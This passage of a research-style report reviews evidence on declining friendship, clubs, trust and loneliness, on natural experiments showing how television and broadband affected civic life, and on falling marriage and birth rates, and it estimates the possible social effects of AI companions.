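One possible cause was the order of the questions. In 2004, the question about confidants came near the end of a long interview, just after a section on clubs and other organisations. People who mentioned a club had to answer more questions about it, and the interviewer might ask for a leader's name and telephone number. Some people may have learned that saying "nobody" would shorten the interview. But this can't be the whole explanation. People who belonged to no organisations skipped the extra questions, yet the share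 of them naming nobody rose from 8% in 1987 to 34% in 2004.

Fischer also considered a random recording error. If the survey had wrongly recorded a random fifth of the 1985 participants as naming nobody, the share naming nobody would have been 27%, close to the 25% in the unweighted 2004 data.

In their reply, *Models and Marginals* (2009), McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears agreed that the 2004 survey recorded too many people as having no confidants, but they still thought that networks had shrunk. Wrongly recording people at random as having no confidants would not change the average number of names given by everyone else, but that average also fell, from about 3.3 to 2.8. After removing the answers they estimated to be false, they put the share of isolated people at 6% in 1985 and 10% in 2004.

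This is a good argument against a purely random error but a weaker one against fatigue, since a tired person might give two names instead of four.

Later research gives more reasons to distrust the 2004 result. Paik and Sanchagrin (abstract in Lewis, 2013, *Buddy system*) found that the number of confidants people named depended strongly on who interviewed them. *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017) points out that the interviews took place during a heated election period, when people may have taken "important matters" to mean politics. Someone who talked to her sister every day, but never about the election, might not have named her.

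The share of Americans without a confidant probably rose by a few percentage points at most between 1985 and 2004, and may not have risen at all. Answers to survey questions about close friends are consistent with this. In 1986, 5% of people said they had no close friends outside the family, and in 1998, 9% said they had no good friends they felt close to, but the two questions were worded differently.

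The dispute also shows that asking the same question twice isn't enough to measure a change. A future survey could make a similar mistake by asking about confidants after twenty questions about chatbots. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the questions in the same order, comparing interviewers, and checking whether people with busy social lives appear to have no friends.

The General Social Survey also asks how often people spend an evening with friends, and the answers have been much more stable. Fischer reports that 10% never did so in the mid-1980s and 9% in 2002 to 2006. The survey may miss some of the decline seen in the time diaries because its answer options are broad. Someone who goes from three evenings a month to two can answer "several times a month" both times. Fischer's comparison also ends in 2006, before the steepest fall in time with friends.

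### Clubs and trust

The decline of American clubs started much earlier. Putnam set out the figures in a mid-1990s article for *The American Prospect*. Time diaries from 1965, 1975 and 1985 suggested that Americans had come to spend perhaps a quarter less time visiting and socialising informally, and about half as much time on clubs and organisations. Parent-teacher associations, the Red Cross, trade unions and bowling leagues had lost between 25% and 50% of their members or participants over two to three decades. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of people who had attended a meeting on town or school affairs fell by 39%.

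Trust in other people fell too, by about 20% to 25% in the General Social Survey from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, while group memberships fell by 15% to 20%. When Putnam compared people with similar levels of education, he found larger falls of about 30% for trust and 25% for memberships. The overall falls were smaller because many more Americans were going to college over this period, and people with more education tend to join more groups and trust others more.

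Fischer objects that many of the declines in Putnam's later book, *Bowling Alone*, appear only after an adjustment for education. The adjusted figures are better for finding out whether something was pushing people apart, but the smaller, unadjusted falls are more relevant to how connected American society was.

Another objection is that Putnam counted old-fashioned clubs and missed new kinds of association. Support groups and neighbourhood watches seemed to be spreading, and organisations such as the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had grown enormously. Putnam replied that most members of these large organisations never meet, though they may pay a subscription and care about the same cause.

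This answer works for the Sierra Club but not for support groups, whose members do meet. The survey itself shows some sign of new groups, since membership held up in hobby and garden clubs, nationality groups and the category "other", where people would presumably have put any group not listed. Still, total membership fell, so new groups don't seem to have made up for the losses. Putnam's figures stop in the early 1990s, before most online groups existed, so they are better evidence of when the decline began than of how things stand now.

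### Loneliness

Loneliness among older people has mostly not risen in recent decades, which suggests that less contact doesn't always make people lonelier. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* found that loneliness fell overall and in most social groups between 1998 and 2018. In Sweden, *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found no significant change in loneliness from 1992 to 2021, or in isolation from 2002 to 2021. Older Americans became lonelier during the pandemic, but by 2024 their loneliness was back to its earlier level, according to the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Loneliness and isolation*.

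In-person contact can fall for years without a matching rise in loneliness, perhaps because people adjust what they want from others as their lives change, or because phone calls and messages are enough to keep them from feeling lonely.

The evidence on young people is more worrying, though it covers fewer years. The OECD found that between 2018 and 2022 Europeans came to feel slightly less supported and slightly less satisfied with their relationships, and slightly fewer said they never felt lonely. The Star reports that young people were the most likely to feel their relationships had got worse. Because the pandemic fell in the middle of this period, the comparison can't show whether these feelings would have worsened without it.

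The problem also varies by country. In Ireland, 5.6% of young people felt lonely most or all of the time in both 2022 and 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Young people report higher levels of loneliness than their elders do* (2025). The OECD's *Inequalities in social connections* reports that across OECD countries as a whole, people aged 16 to 24 still had the most active social lives and were less lonely than people over 65. Young people had more contact than other groups to begin with, though they have since lost more.

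Long-term data are scarcer outside rich Western countries. The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that about one person in six worldwide was lonely, but a single estimate can't show a trend. In China, *Trends in the prevalence of social isolation among middle and older adults* found that isolation fell from 2011 to 2013, then rose through 2018.

*Changes in social isolation and loneliness prevalence during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the share of isolated people in Japan fell from 27.4% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2021, while average loneliness rose from 5.03 to 5.86 on a scale from 3 to 12. These figures cover only one year of a pandemic, so we can infer little from them about the long-term trend in Japan.

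### Before AI companions

By the mid-1970s, Americans were spending less time in clubs and more of their leisure alone, and trust was falling. Young Europeans were seeing their friends less by 2015, and Americans' time with friends fell fastest after about 2013. Loneliness in Europe rose slightly between 2018 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few companion apps are older, but far too few people used them to explain changes this large, many of which began before any such app existed. AI companions could still have contributed to the fall in socialising since then.

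These older changes affect what AI companions might do now. By 2018, Americans aged 19 to 65 had an average of about two hours of solitary leisure a day. An AI companion could fill much of that time without reducing the time they spend with other people. But someone who now sees friends once a fortnight instead of every week has less contact to spare. Young people are in this position more often than before, and they are also among the most likely to use AI for company.

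The older decline is also large compared with the likely effect of AI companions so far. In the earlier example of daily users, AI companions lowered average human contact by 0.8 minutes a day. Americans' daily socialising fell by 6 minutes between 2015 and 2025, or 0.6 minutes a year, so the loss in the example would equal about 16 months of that decline.

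## Did television and the internet keep people apart?

Television probably drew people away from clubs and community activities, and fast internet seems to have done the same in Britain. There is less evidence that either made people see much less of their close friends, and some uses of the internet have probably brought people closer together.

Television and the internet are useful comparisons for AI companions because nearly everyone took them up, people mostly enjoyed them at home, and researchers have had decades to look for effects on whole communities.

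### Putnam's case against television

Putnam blames television for much of the decline in American clubs and trust. The dates roughly fit. The share of American homes with a television rose from about 10% in 1950 to 90% by 1959. Viewing hours then grew by 17–20% in the 1960s and another 7–8% in the 1970s. By the mid-1990s, the average American watched three hours a day by a cautious estimate, or about 40% of their free time.

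Putnam also found that older Americans belonged to more groups than younger ones and trusted people more. When he followed people born in the same years through two decades of surveys, they didn't join more groups or become more trusting as they got older, so aging didn't explain the difference. Instead, each generation started out less involved than the one before. After adjusting for education, people born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups on average, and people born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. Putnam points out that the most involved generation was the last to grow up without television.

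The timing of television's spread doesn't perfectly match the decline in civic involvement, which in Putnam's own figures starts with people born in the early 1930s. Someone born in 1932 was already 18 in 1950, when only a tenth of homes had a television. Childhood viewing can't explain why she joined fewer clubs, though television may have changed her habits as a young adult.

Finally, Putnam found that among people of similar age, education and income, those who watched more television belonged to fewer groups and were less trusting. Newspaper readers showed the opposite pattern. People who read newspapers more than average and watched television less belonged to 76% more groups than people who did the reverse. He estimated that the growth in viewing might directly explain between a quarter and a half of the fall in social capital.

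That estimate assumes that watching television caused the difference, but people may also watch more television because their club has closed and they have more free evenings. *Television's Impact on Popular Leisure*, an encyclopaedia essay, suggests that groups may have been declining for other reasons and that television gave people an easy way to spend the time. Putnam ruled out several other explanations, although that doesn't show that television was the cause. Busyness, for example, probably didn't keep people from their clubs, because people who worked longer hours watched almost 30% less television but spent no less time on organisations.

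### Does it matter what people watch?

The political scientist Pippa Norris replied to Putnam in *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (1996). She noted that research comparing advanced democracies had found no uniform fall in voter turnout or in confidence in government. If television damaged civic life wherever people watched it, we might expect such a fall.

Her main objection was that Putnam treated all viewing alike, "as though there is one television experience". In her analysis of an American survey, people who watched more television overall took part in fewer civic and political activities, but people who watched more news and current affairs took part in more. *Civic Engagement, Interpersonal Trust, and Television Use* (Shah, 1998) describes this result and a later one that complicates it: news viewers were no more trusting than other people, but viewers of cheerful sitcoms such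 as *Friends* were. Shah's own analysis of 3,613 questionnaires from 1995 also found that the link between television and social capital depended on the type of programme.

These surveys have the same weakness as Putnam's. A woman who already goes to council meetings has more reason to watch the news, so the meetings may explain her viewing rather than the other way round.

The arrival of television in Canada provides better evidence that content matters, because some districts got public television and others got private television. The economist Mathias Bühler and his co-authors found that voter turnout fell only in districts with public television. Politicians from districts with private television were more likely to speak up for their constituents in Parliament, which the researchers attribute to more relevant coverage. However, turnout doesn't measure other parts of civic life, such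 as belonging to clubs.

Norris and Putnam can both be right. Television takes up an evening whatever is on, but some programmes may give people a reason to get involved the next day. Similarly, an hour spent with an AI companion rehearsing an apology to a friend might have a very different effect from an hour of romantic role-play.

### When television arrives

Researchers studied what television replaced by comparing the time diaries of people with and without a set. They collected the diaries in 1965 in twelve countries, some of which still had few televisions. According to *Television's Impact on Popular Leisure*, people who owned a set watched 79 minutes more at home each day than people who didn't. They spent about 14 minutes less on socialising and conversation combined, roughly a sixth of the extra viewing time. They also slept 12 minutes less, listened to the radio 8 minutes less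 and read books 6 minutes less.

Television owners weren't more isolated overall. They spent less time with friends and neighbours, but about 20 minutes more with their spouses and children, and less time alone. They also spent slightly more time on organisations (5.3 minutes a day against 3.6), which doesn't fit Putnam's argument. The comparison is rough because most of the people without a television lived in eastern Europe, where much else was different too.

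A better test is to study the same place before and after television arrives. The Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues did this in a town they called Notel, which lay in a valley that blocked the signal, and she published the results in *The Impact of Television* (1986). McMillen's comic strip *The Town Without Television, Part 1* recounts that the researchers arrived in 1973, just before broadcasts began. They returned two years later and compared Notel with two similar towns that already had television, one with a single channel and the other with four.

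After television came to Notel, people of all ages took part in fewer social, recreational and community activities. This evidence is more convincing than a survey comparing heavy and light viewers, because the residents hadn't chosen when the signal would reach them. But only one town gained television. If its sports hall had closed in the same two years, participation might have fallen anyway.

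### Mountains and television in Java

The strongest evidence comes from Indonesia, where Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, compared just over 600 villages in eastern and central Java. Television stations placed their transmitters to reach the big cities. Villages behind mountains received fewer channels than nearby villages with a clear line of sight to a transmitter.

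Villages close to cities might differ from remote ones in other ways, so Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for altitude and distance to towns. He also checked whether villages with good reception already differed in 1990, before private television reached them. After dropping two outliers among the 155 subdistricts, he found no clear sign that they did.

Each extra channel had these effects:

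| Measure | Change with each extra channel |
|---|---|
| Television and radio use | 14 minutes more a day |
| Number of social groups in the village | 7% fewer |
| Types of social activity per adult in three months | 4% fewer |
| Adults who trust people in general | About 4 percentage points fewer |
| Attendance at meetings about a road project | 3% lower |
| Number of people who spoke at those meetings | No clear change |
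| Money missing from the road project | No increase |

The 14 minutes were half television and half radio, probably because places with good television reception also had good radio reception. Villagers already spent about three hours a day on the two, so the study measures the effect of more broadcasting rather than of its arrival.

The average Javanese village had 179 groups, or one for every 15 adults, so a 7% fall means about 12 fewer groups. The losses were largest among groups linked to village government, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer teams that maintain public works. The number of savings clubs, in which members pay into a shared pot and take turns receiving it, fell by 14%. Religious, women's and health groups showed no clear decline.

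Olken found no sign that people replaced meetings with visits to friends at home. If anything, visits also fell where reception was better, though the result was not significant in every version of the analysis. The fall was largest for visits to and from households without a television. Olken suggests that people who owned one increasingly preferred to stay in and watch it. If so, people without a television lost company because of their neighbours' viewing. Members who never watch television also lose their savings club when it closes. Similarly, the friends of someone with an AI companion could see less of that person.

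Trust in people in general also fell by about 4 percentage points, a large drop given that only 25% of villagers said that most people could be trusted. Trust in people from the same village fell by 5 points, but trust in people from the same neighbourhood hardly changed. Villagers may have kept trusting people they saw every day while becoming warier of those they saw less often. What they watched on television could also have made them more suspicious.

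Some of these results are less certain than others. Village leaders' reports showed an 11% fall in attendance at group meetings for each extra channel. The villagers' own answers to Olken showed a fall of only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

### The second test

Olken also used the spread of private television across Indonesia. Outside the capital and a few other cities, most people had only the government channel until 1993. By the mid-2000s, there were 11 national channels, but the number people could receive varied by place. He compared surveys from 1990 and 1991 with surveys from 2003 to see whether participation had changed differently in places that could receive more channels.

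Each extra channel reduced the share of people who had taken part in any social organisation in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When Olken used a physical model of how signals travel over mountains to isolate the differences in reception caused by the landscape, the estimated fall grew to 8 points. Both estimates show a fall, but they differ enough that the size of the effect is uncertain.

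The effect on the organisations themselves is harder to establish. Olken had data on which of four types of organisation each village had: sports, arts, public service and youth. Each extra channel was associated with 0.014 fewer types, but this result shrank and became statistically insignificant when he isolated the effect of mountains.

The second test is weaker support for the first than it might appear, because it also relied on village heads' reports of which channels people could receive. When Olken used such reports in the Java study, he found no significant effect on viewing time or the number of organisations. The village heads may have counted channels too fuzzy to watch, in which case their reports are a poor guide to how much television people saw.

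Over the same period, the average number of types of organisation in a village rose from 2.8 to 3.2. If television did harm, other changes more than made up for it. Someone who looked only at the national trend would have concluded that television did no damage.

### Did the villages become worse run?

Putnam and others argue that communities with less social capital are worse governed. Olken could test this because every village in the Java study was building a road with public money. The villages planned the work at open meetings and held three more to account for the spending. Olken's team attended the meetings and recorded who came and what they discussed.

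Fewer people came to meetings in places with better television reception, but about as many spoke. They were just as likely to raise problems with corruption and to take serious action, such as asking for an outside audit. The people who stayed away may have been those who wouldn't have spoken anyway. But attendance fell most clearly among village officials and other local leaders, so that can't be the whole explanation.

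Engineers then dug into the finished roads, measured the materials, and compared the likely cost with what the village said it had spent. On average, about a quarter of the money was unaccounted for. Villages with more channels had no more money missing. Most estimates suggested they had slightly less, but that difference lost statistical significance when Olken changed which villages he included.

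This is evidence against the idea that weaker social ties must lead to worse government, but it is quite narrow. The roads were part of a national programme with World Bank funding, compulsory public meetings and, in some villages, outside audits. Those rules may have prevented any harm from lower participation. A village with weaker social ties might still find it harder to organise something nobody requires, such as demanding a new school.

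People may also have been glad of the extra channels. *Television, Health, and Happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2023) used a similar accident of geography in West Germany, where only some areas could receive commercial television through an aerial. The extra viewing didn't harm people's health, and it made them more satisfied with their lives. Olken studied a different country, so we can't simply combine the results, but together they suggest that a medium could please its viewers while their local clubs lost members.

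### What would the Java result imply for AI?

Olken estimates that each extra minute of television and radio a day reduced the number of types of social activity a villager took part in by 0.30%. The average villager took part in 4.3 types over three months. If each minute with an AI companion had the same effect, someone who used one for 30 minutes a day would take part in 9% fewer types, or about 0.4 fewer for the average villager.

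The estimate is imprecise. Within the usual margin of error, 30 minutes a day could mean from about 1% more types of activity to 19% fewer.

The effect on a whole society would depend on how many people used AI companions. In the earlier example, 4% of adults spent an hour a day with one, which averages 2.4 minutes a day across all adults. At the rate found in Java, that would reduce participation by 0.7%, which would be hard to detect in surveys.

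The Java figure might not apply to AI. It is valid only if the extra channels affected people solely through the time they spent on television and radio, but programmes that made people less trusting could also have kept them at home. The figure also comes from villages where nearly everyone was watching, so it includes the effect of neighbours staying in and groups closing. A lone AI user in a town with busy clubs would be much less affected by such changes.

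AI might also replace other media rather than time with people. When the Javanese villagers added broadcasting to their day, some of that time came from meetings. A modern AI user could give up television, social media or games instead. But a chatbot, unlike television, can hold a conversation, so it might replace more human contact per minute than television did.

### The internet's early reversal

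Early research on the internet shows the risk of judging a new technology too quickly. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer people, and feel lonelier and more depressed. The effects were small, and the study had no comparison group without internet access.

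Kraut and his colleagues then went back to many of the same people. In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), they reported that most of the harmful effects had faded. They also followed a new group of about 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, heavier internet users generally became more involved with other people. Outgoing people and those with plenty of social support gained most, while introverts who used the internet heavily tended to become lonelier.

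One likely reason for the change is that the internet had become more useful for keeping in touch. In 1995, few of a person's friends and relatives would have had email, but many did a few years later. Beginners may also have learned to use the internet better, or the first result may have been partly due to chance.

Having more friends online made the internet better for connecting with them, but an AI companion doesn't become better at connecting its user with friends just because those friends get one too. The harm could still fade for other reasons, such as people growing bored or learning when to stop.

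Later American surveys also looked fairly positive for the internet. Jones found in data from the 2000s that people who spent more hours online had more social capital, though the link weakened after about 20 hours a week. But sociable people may have had more reason to go online, so a natural experiment is more informative.

### Faster broadband, fewer volunteers

Andrea Geraci and colleagues found a natural experiment in Britain's old telephone network. Early broadband ran over copper wires and was slower in homes farther from the local telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out the network long before the internet, so two similar households could get very different speeds. The researchers combined the locations of the exchanges with surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly from 1997 to 2017.

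Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, and so having faster internet, made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations. The drop was 10.3% for volunteering associations and 19% for political parties. The researchers calculated that this changed participation for about 450,000 people.

Friendships seem to have suffered less. ISPreview's *Broadband Access Reduced UK Cinema Visits and Civic Engagement* (2018) reports that an early version of the study found fewer trips to the cinema but no change in how often people met friends.

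A likely explanation is that friends can reschedule, while a committee meets at a fixed time. Many of the benefits of volunteering also go to other people, so a volunteer who stays home may not feel that she is missing much. If AI companions have the same effect, participation in local groups might fall before people see less of their friends. A survey of friendship alone would then miss the early decline.

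### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans about $100 to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed up about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. So Facebook did displace human contact, but much of the time spent on it would not have gone to people anyway.

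People who left Facebook became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations on a combined measure of well-being. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the comparison group, which suggests that some had been using it more than they wanted to.

A much larger trial before the 2020 election, also led by Allcott, found smaller gains. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.06 standard deviations better than those who left for one week, and for Instagram the difference was 0.04. These effects are about as small as the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI, although the trials measured different things. Neither the Facebook trials nor the AI trial can show what would happen if everyone quit at once.

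### Communication or a feed?

Norris's point about television probably applies even more to the internet, which people use both to call family and to watch videos of strangers. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, compares online activities among 15-year-olds in 47 countries.

Teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media, gaming or browsing for fun were less satisfied with their lives than those who spent less than an hour a day on them. For communication, news, learning and making things, life satisfaction was highest at one to three hours a day. Above three hours, it was lower among girls and hardly different among boys.

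The researchers used surveys of people aged 15 and over in Latin America to compare platforms. They grouped WhatsApp with Facebook because people mainly use them to keep in touch, and X with Instagram and TikTok because an algorithm largely chooses what users see. In Mexico, people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives. Those who used the other platforms more tended to have more negative emotions and more mental health problems.

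In 11 of 17 Latin American countries, the link with life satisfaction was more favourable for the communication platforms. The difference was statistically significant in five of them, and no country showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

These are correlations, and Helliwell and colleagues don't claim to show cause. People with many friends have more reason to use WhatsApp, and an unhappy teenager may watch videos to distract herself. The division between platforms is also unclear. Facebook has an algorithmic feed too, and Americans felt slightly better after leaving it, but Latin Americans who used it were happier. The two groups may use it differently, or happier Latin Americans may be more likely to use Facebook.

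The chapter also compares social media use with belonging at school. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain associated with light rather than heavy social media use. In the full sample of 47 countries, it was six times as large. The number of hours that young people in a country spent on social media barely predicted how happy they were compared with older people there.

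### How do AI companions compare?

An AI companion combines features of several older media. The hours in the table come from different groups of people, so they are only a rough guide.

| Medium | Hours of use | Does it reply? | Is it fitted to the user? | Is another person at the other end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | About three hours a day for the average American in the 1990s | No | No, apart from the choice of channel | No, but people can watch together |
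| Messaging | Varies widely | Yes | Yes, because friends know each other | Yes |
| Algorithmic feeds | About an hour a day for Facebook users in the 2018 trial | Sometimes, through comments | Yes, an algorithm picks the posts | Sometimes, often a stranger |
| AI companion | About 47 minutes a day among social users in one survey | Yes, almost at once | Yes, it writes each reply for the user | No |

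People watch television for three hours a day, which is 75 times the 2.4-minute average used above for AI companions. For AI companions to have a comparable effect on society, many more people would have to use them, or each minute would have to do much more harm.

In the 1965 diaries, a sixth of the time spent on television seems to have come from socialising and conversation. If the same share applied to AI companions, a user who spent an hour a day with one would lose about 10 minutes of human company, half the 20 minutes assumed in the earlier example.

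People tend to give up activities that meet the same need as a new one. Television reduced the time people spent on radio and reading, and AI companions might reduce the time they spend talking with each other. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that chatting with an AI relieved loneliness about as well as chatting with a person, which fits this pattern. People who have friends to call may be less likely to call them after an AI has eased their loneliness.

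Broadcasters have to please many people with the same programme, so some evenings nothing good is on. An AI companion can talk about whatever its user likes at any hour, which removes one of the ordinary reasons to go out. People seem to tire of AI companions somewhat, though, as Kirk and colleagues found with their warm AI. An AI tailored to its user could also encourage human contact, for example by suggesting that they call a sister who is having an operation.

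AI companions differ most from messaging in that there is no other person in the conversation. A message to a friend keeps the friendship going, and either person can suggest meeting. Television doesn't connect the viewer to another person either, but families watched it together and colleagues could talk about last night's programme. Conversations with an AI companion are usually private, and nobody else has had the same one.

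On this last point, AI companions are more like television watched alone than the internet that helped people keep in touch. The hopeful result from *Internet Paradox Revisited* is therefore a poor guide to the effects of AI companions, unless people mainly use them to prepare for conversations with one another.

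## Why have marriage and births fallen, and could AI lower them further?

Marriage and births had been falling for years before AI companions became common, and in some countries both have recently risen a little. Births fell partly because fewer people live as couples and partly because couples have fewer children. AI romance could keep some people single for longer, but no study yet seems to have shown that it has changed marriage or birth rates anywhere.

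### The latest figures

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if birth rates at each age stayed at the current year's levels throughout her life. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The table shows the rate just before the recent fall began and the latest annual figure.

| Country | Before the fall | Latest rate | Marriages |
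|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.12 (2007) | 1.57 (2025) | 6.1 per 1,000 people in 2023, down from 8.2 in 2000 |
| South Korea | 1.24 (2015) | 0.80 (2025) | Up 8.1% in 2025 |
| Japan | 1.45 (2015) | 1.14 (2025) | 489,119 in 2025, up 0.8% |
| Finland | 1.87 (2010) | 1.30 (2025) | 22,082 in 2025, up 3.1% |

Marriage mostly started falling before AI relationships became common. The number of marriages in Japan peaked in the early 1970s, and the American marriage rate has been falling since the early 1980s. In South Korea, the number of marriages fell every year from 2012 to 2022. Finland's marriage rate fell almost continuously from 2008 to 2019, according to The Nomad Today.

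The United States is the only one of the four with no sign of a recovery in births. Its fertility rate was 1.57 in 2025, a record low, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by To Vima. CTV News' *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall* reports that births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 have fallen by nearly 23% since 2007. Japan's rate fell for the tenth year in a row, but by the smallest amount in five years, and it rose in 13 prefectures, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s fertility rates rise in 13 prefectures* (2026). Finland's rate rose from 1.25 in 2024 to 1.30 in 2025, as Statistics Finland's *Births 2025* shows.

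South Korea's fertility rate has had the strongest recovery, from a low of 0.72 in 2023. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births have risen for 27 months in a row. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, and the fertility rate for the third quarter was 0.9.

Korean marriages, a sign of future births, rose by 3.4% over the first nine months of 2026, despite falling by 11.7% in September. Kim (2026), in *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도*, explains that marriages had jumped by 20.1% in September 2025, and that the Chuseok holiday was in September in 2026, which left couples fewer days to register.

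AI use presumably grew in South Korea throughout this recovery. AI companions may still have prevented some marriages there, but if so, other changes have more than offset that loss.

### Fewer couples or fewer children per couple?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women of childbearing age, 600 live with a partner and have 60 births a year in total, while the rest have none. If the number with a partner fell to 570 and the birth rate among couples stayed the same, there would be 57 births. A drop of three percentage points in the share of women with a partner would therefore cut births by 5%. If the birth rate among couples also fell by 5%, there would be about 54 births, nearly 10% fewer than at the start.

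In the United States, the cause of falling births seems to have changed. Burn-Murdoch (2025), in *The Relationship Recession Is Going Global*, points out that the average number of children per woman fell from almost four to two between 1960 and 1980, while the share of women in married couples fell only modestly. Couples were choosing smaller families. More recently, births have fallen mostly because there are fewer couples. He calculates that if rates of marriage and cohabitation had stayed constant over the past decade, American fertility would have risen.

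This calculation probably overstates how much the lack of couples matters, because it assumes that the missing couples would have had as many children as the existing ones. Some people stay single, or put off moving in with someone, because they don't want children yet. If they had found a partner anyway, they would probably have had fewer children than other couples.

In Finland, by contrast, *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?* (Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä, 2022) found that nearly three-quarters of the fall in first births in the 2010s came from couples who put off having a first child or never had one. A little over a quarter came from fewer marriages, fewer people moving in together and more couples separating, and the fall in marriages accounted for most of that.

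An opinion column in The Irish Times (2025) cites another of Burn-Murdoch's findings, that Finnish couples who move in together are now more likely to split up than to have a child. A fall in the share of couples having children could produce this reversal even if separations had not increased, and the results of Hellstrand and colleagues suggest that this fall was larger than any change in separations.

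Falling marriage rates don't always mean that fewer people are living as couples. *Cohabitation and Marriage Formation in Times of Fertility Decline* found that first marriage rates in Sweden fell during the 2010s, while people moved in together at almost the same rate as before. First births also fell over that decade.

In South Korea, the decline in marriage lowered births in both 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 higher birth rates among married women more than made up for it. Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, divided the yearly change in births among women aged 25 to 44 into several parts. In 2023, births fell by about 18,400, and a drop in the share of women aged 25 to 34 who were married accounted for about 11,200 of that decline. In 2024, births rose by about 8,500. The continued fall in the share of married women would alone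 have reduced births by about 8,500, but higher birth rates among married women in their thirties added about 14,500.

Marriage may still explain much of the 2024 recovery. Many couples had postponed their weddings during the pandemic, and newlyweds are more likely than other married people to have a first child soon. A rise in weddings can therefore raise the birth rate among married women even while the share of women who are married keeps falling. The data needed for the same split for 2025 weren't available when Lee wrote.

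An AI companion that kept people single would mainly affect the number of couples. Having fewer couples accounts for the smaller part of the fall in births if Finland is typical, but most of it if the United States is.

### The main explanations

**Cost and housing.** American births usually fall in a recession and recover afterwards, but they kept falling through the long expansion that followed the recession of 2007 to 2009. In *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (2022), the economists Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue found that unemployment, housing costs, childcare costs and student debt couldn't explain the decline.

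Costs also don't explain why births fell most among teenagers and women in their early twenties. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) reports that American birth rates fell by 70% among women aged 15 to 19 between 2007 and 2024, and by 47% at ages 20 to 24. They fell by only 7% at ages 30 to 34 and rose by 14% at 35 to 39. Many of the missing births would have been unintended, and childcare costs probably had little to do with those. Many people would also welcome fewer teenage pregnancies.

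Finland offers better evidence for economic insecurity as an explanation. *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019* compared women from 153 educational groups. The fertility rate fell by around 40% in fields such as information technology and the arts, and by around 20% in health and teaching, where jobs are more secure. Differences in unemployment, income and public employment explained about a quarter of the variation between groups, and two-fifths for first births. But births fell in nearly every field, so insecurity seems to explain the differences between groups better than the overall decline.

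**Education and work.** People who study for longer and establish a career first tend to have children later. In Finland, the average age at first marriage in 2025 was 32.6 for women and 34.4 for men, according to Statistics Finland's *Changes in marital status 2025* (2026). Delay temporarily lowers the total fertility rate, even if women eventually have just as many children, because some births move into later years. Delay can't fully explain the fall in the Nordic countries, where researchers also expect women to have fewer children over their lifetimes.

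In the United States, births have declined at every level of education, so more women going to university can't explain most of the fall. Kearney and Levine conclude in the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad Based Across Education Levels* that whole generations have changed their behaviour.

**Changed priorities.** Kearney and Levine's preferred explanation is that younger generations put less emphasis on starting a family early, perhaps because they expect more from their careers, relationships and free time. This fits a decline that is spread across society and has outlasted the recession. The evidence is largely indirect, since they reached this explanation after others had failed. Why priorities changed is also unclear, though digital media are one possible reason.

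Better contraception and teenagers waiting longer to have sex explain much of the fall in American teenage births before 2008. Myers argues in ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) that access to contraception and abortion changed too little after 2007, and at the wrong time, to explain the fall in births that followed.

But teenagers did start using contraception more. In the national survey that Myers and Hooper analyse, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% in 2002 to 94% in 2017–2019. The share who had had sex in the past month barely changed, from 24% to 25%. So teenagers seem to be having less unprotected sex because they use more contraception, rather than because they have less sex. Among women in their late twenties, by contrast, the share who had recently had sex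 fell from 75% to 61%.

These explanations are compatible. Christian Today's *Decline in marriage and relationships among factors driving global fertility slump* describes a review led by the demographer Tomáš Sobotka that attributes falling fertility to a combination of fewer relationships, economic insecurity, later parenthood and changing attitudes. More than a quarter of the world's people now live in countries with a fertility rate below 1.3 children per woman.

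### Television, broadband and families

Several natural experiments suggest that media can change how many children people have. Some of the effects come from what people watch rather than how long they watch it.

Brazilian soap operas of the 1970s and 1980s mostly showed small families. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas of Brazil that gained access at different times to Globo, the network that made most of these soaps. Women had fewer children in areas that could receive Globo, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in those areas were also more likely to name children after soap characters, which suggests that the stories mattered as well as the time spent watching television.

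Jensen and Oster (2009) followed villages in rural India as cable television arrived. In *The Power of TV*, they report that women became less accepting of domestic violence, showed less preference for sons, gained more say in their own lives and had fewer children. A fall in births can therefore come from women having more choice, so not every such fall should be treated as damage.

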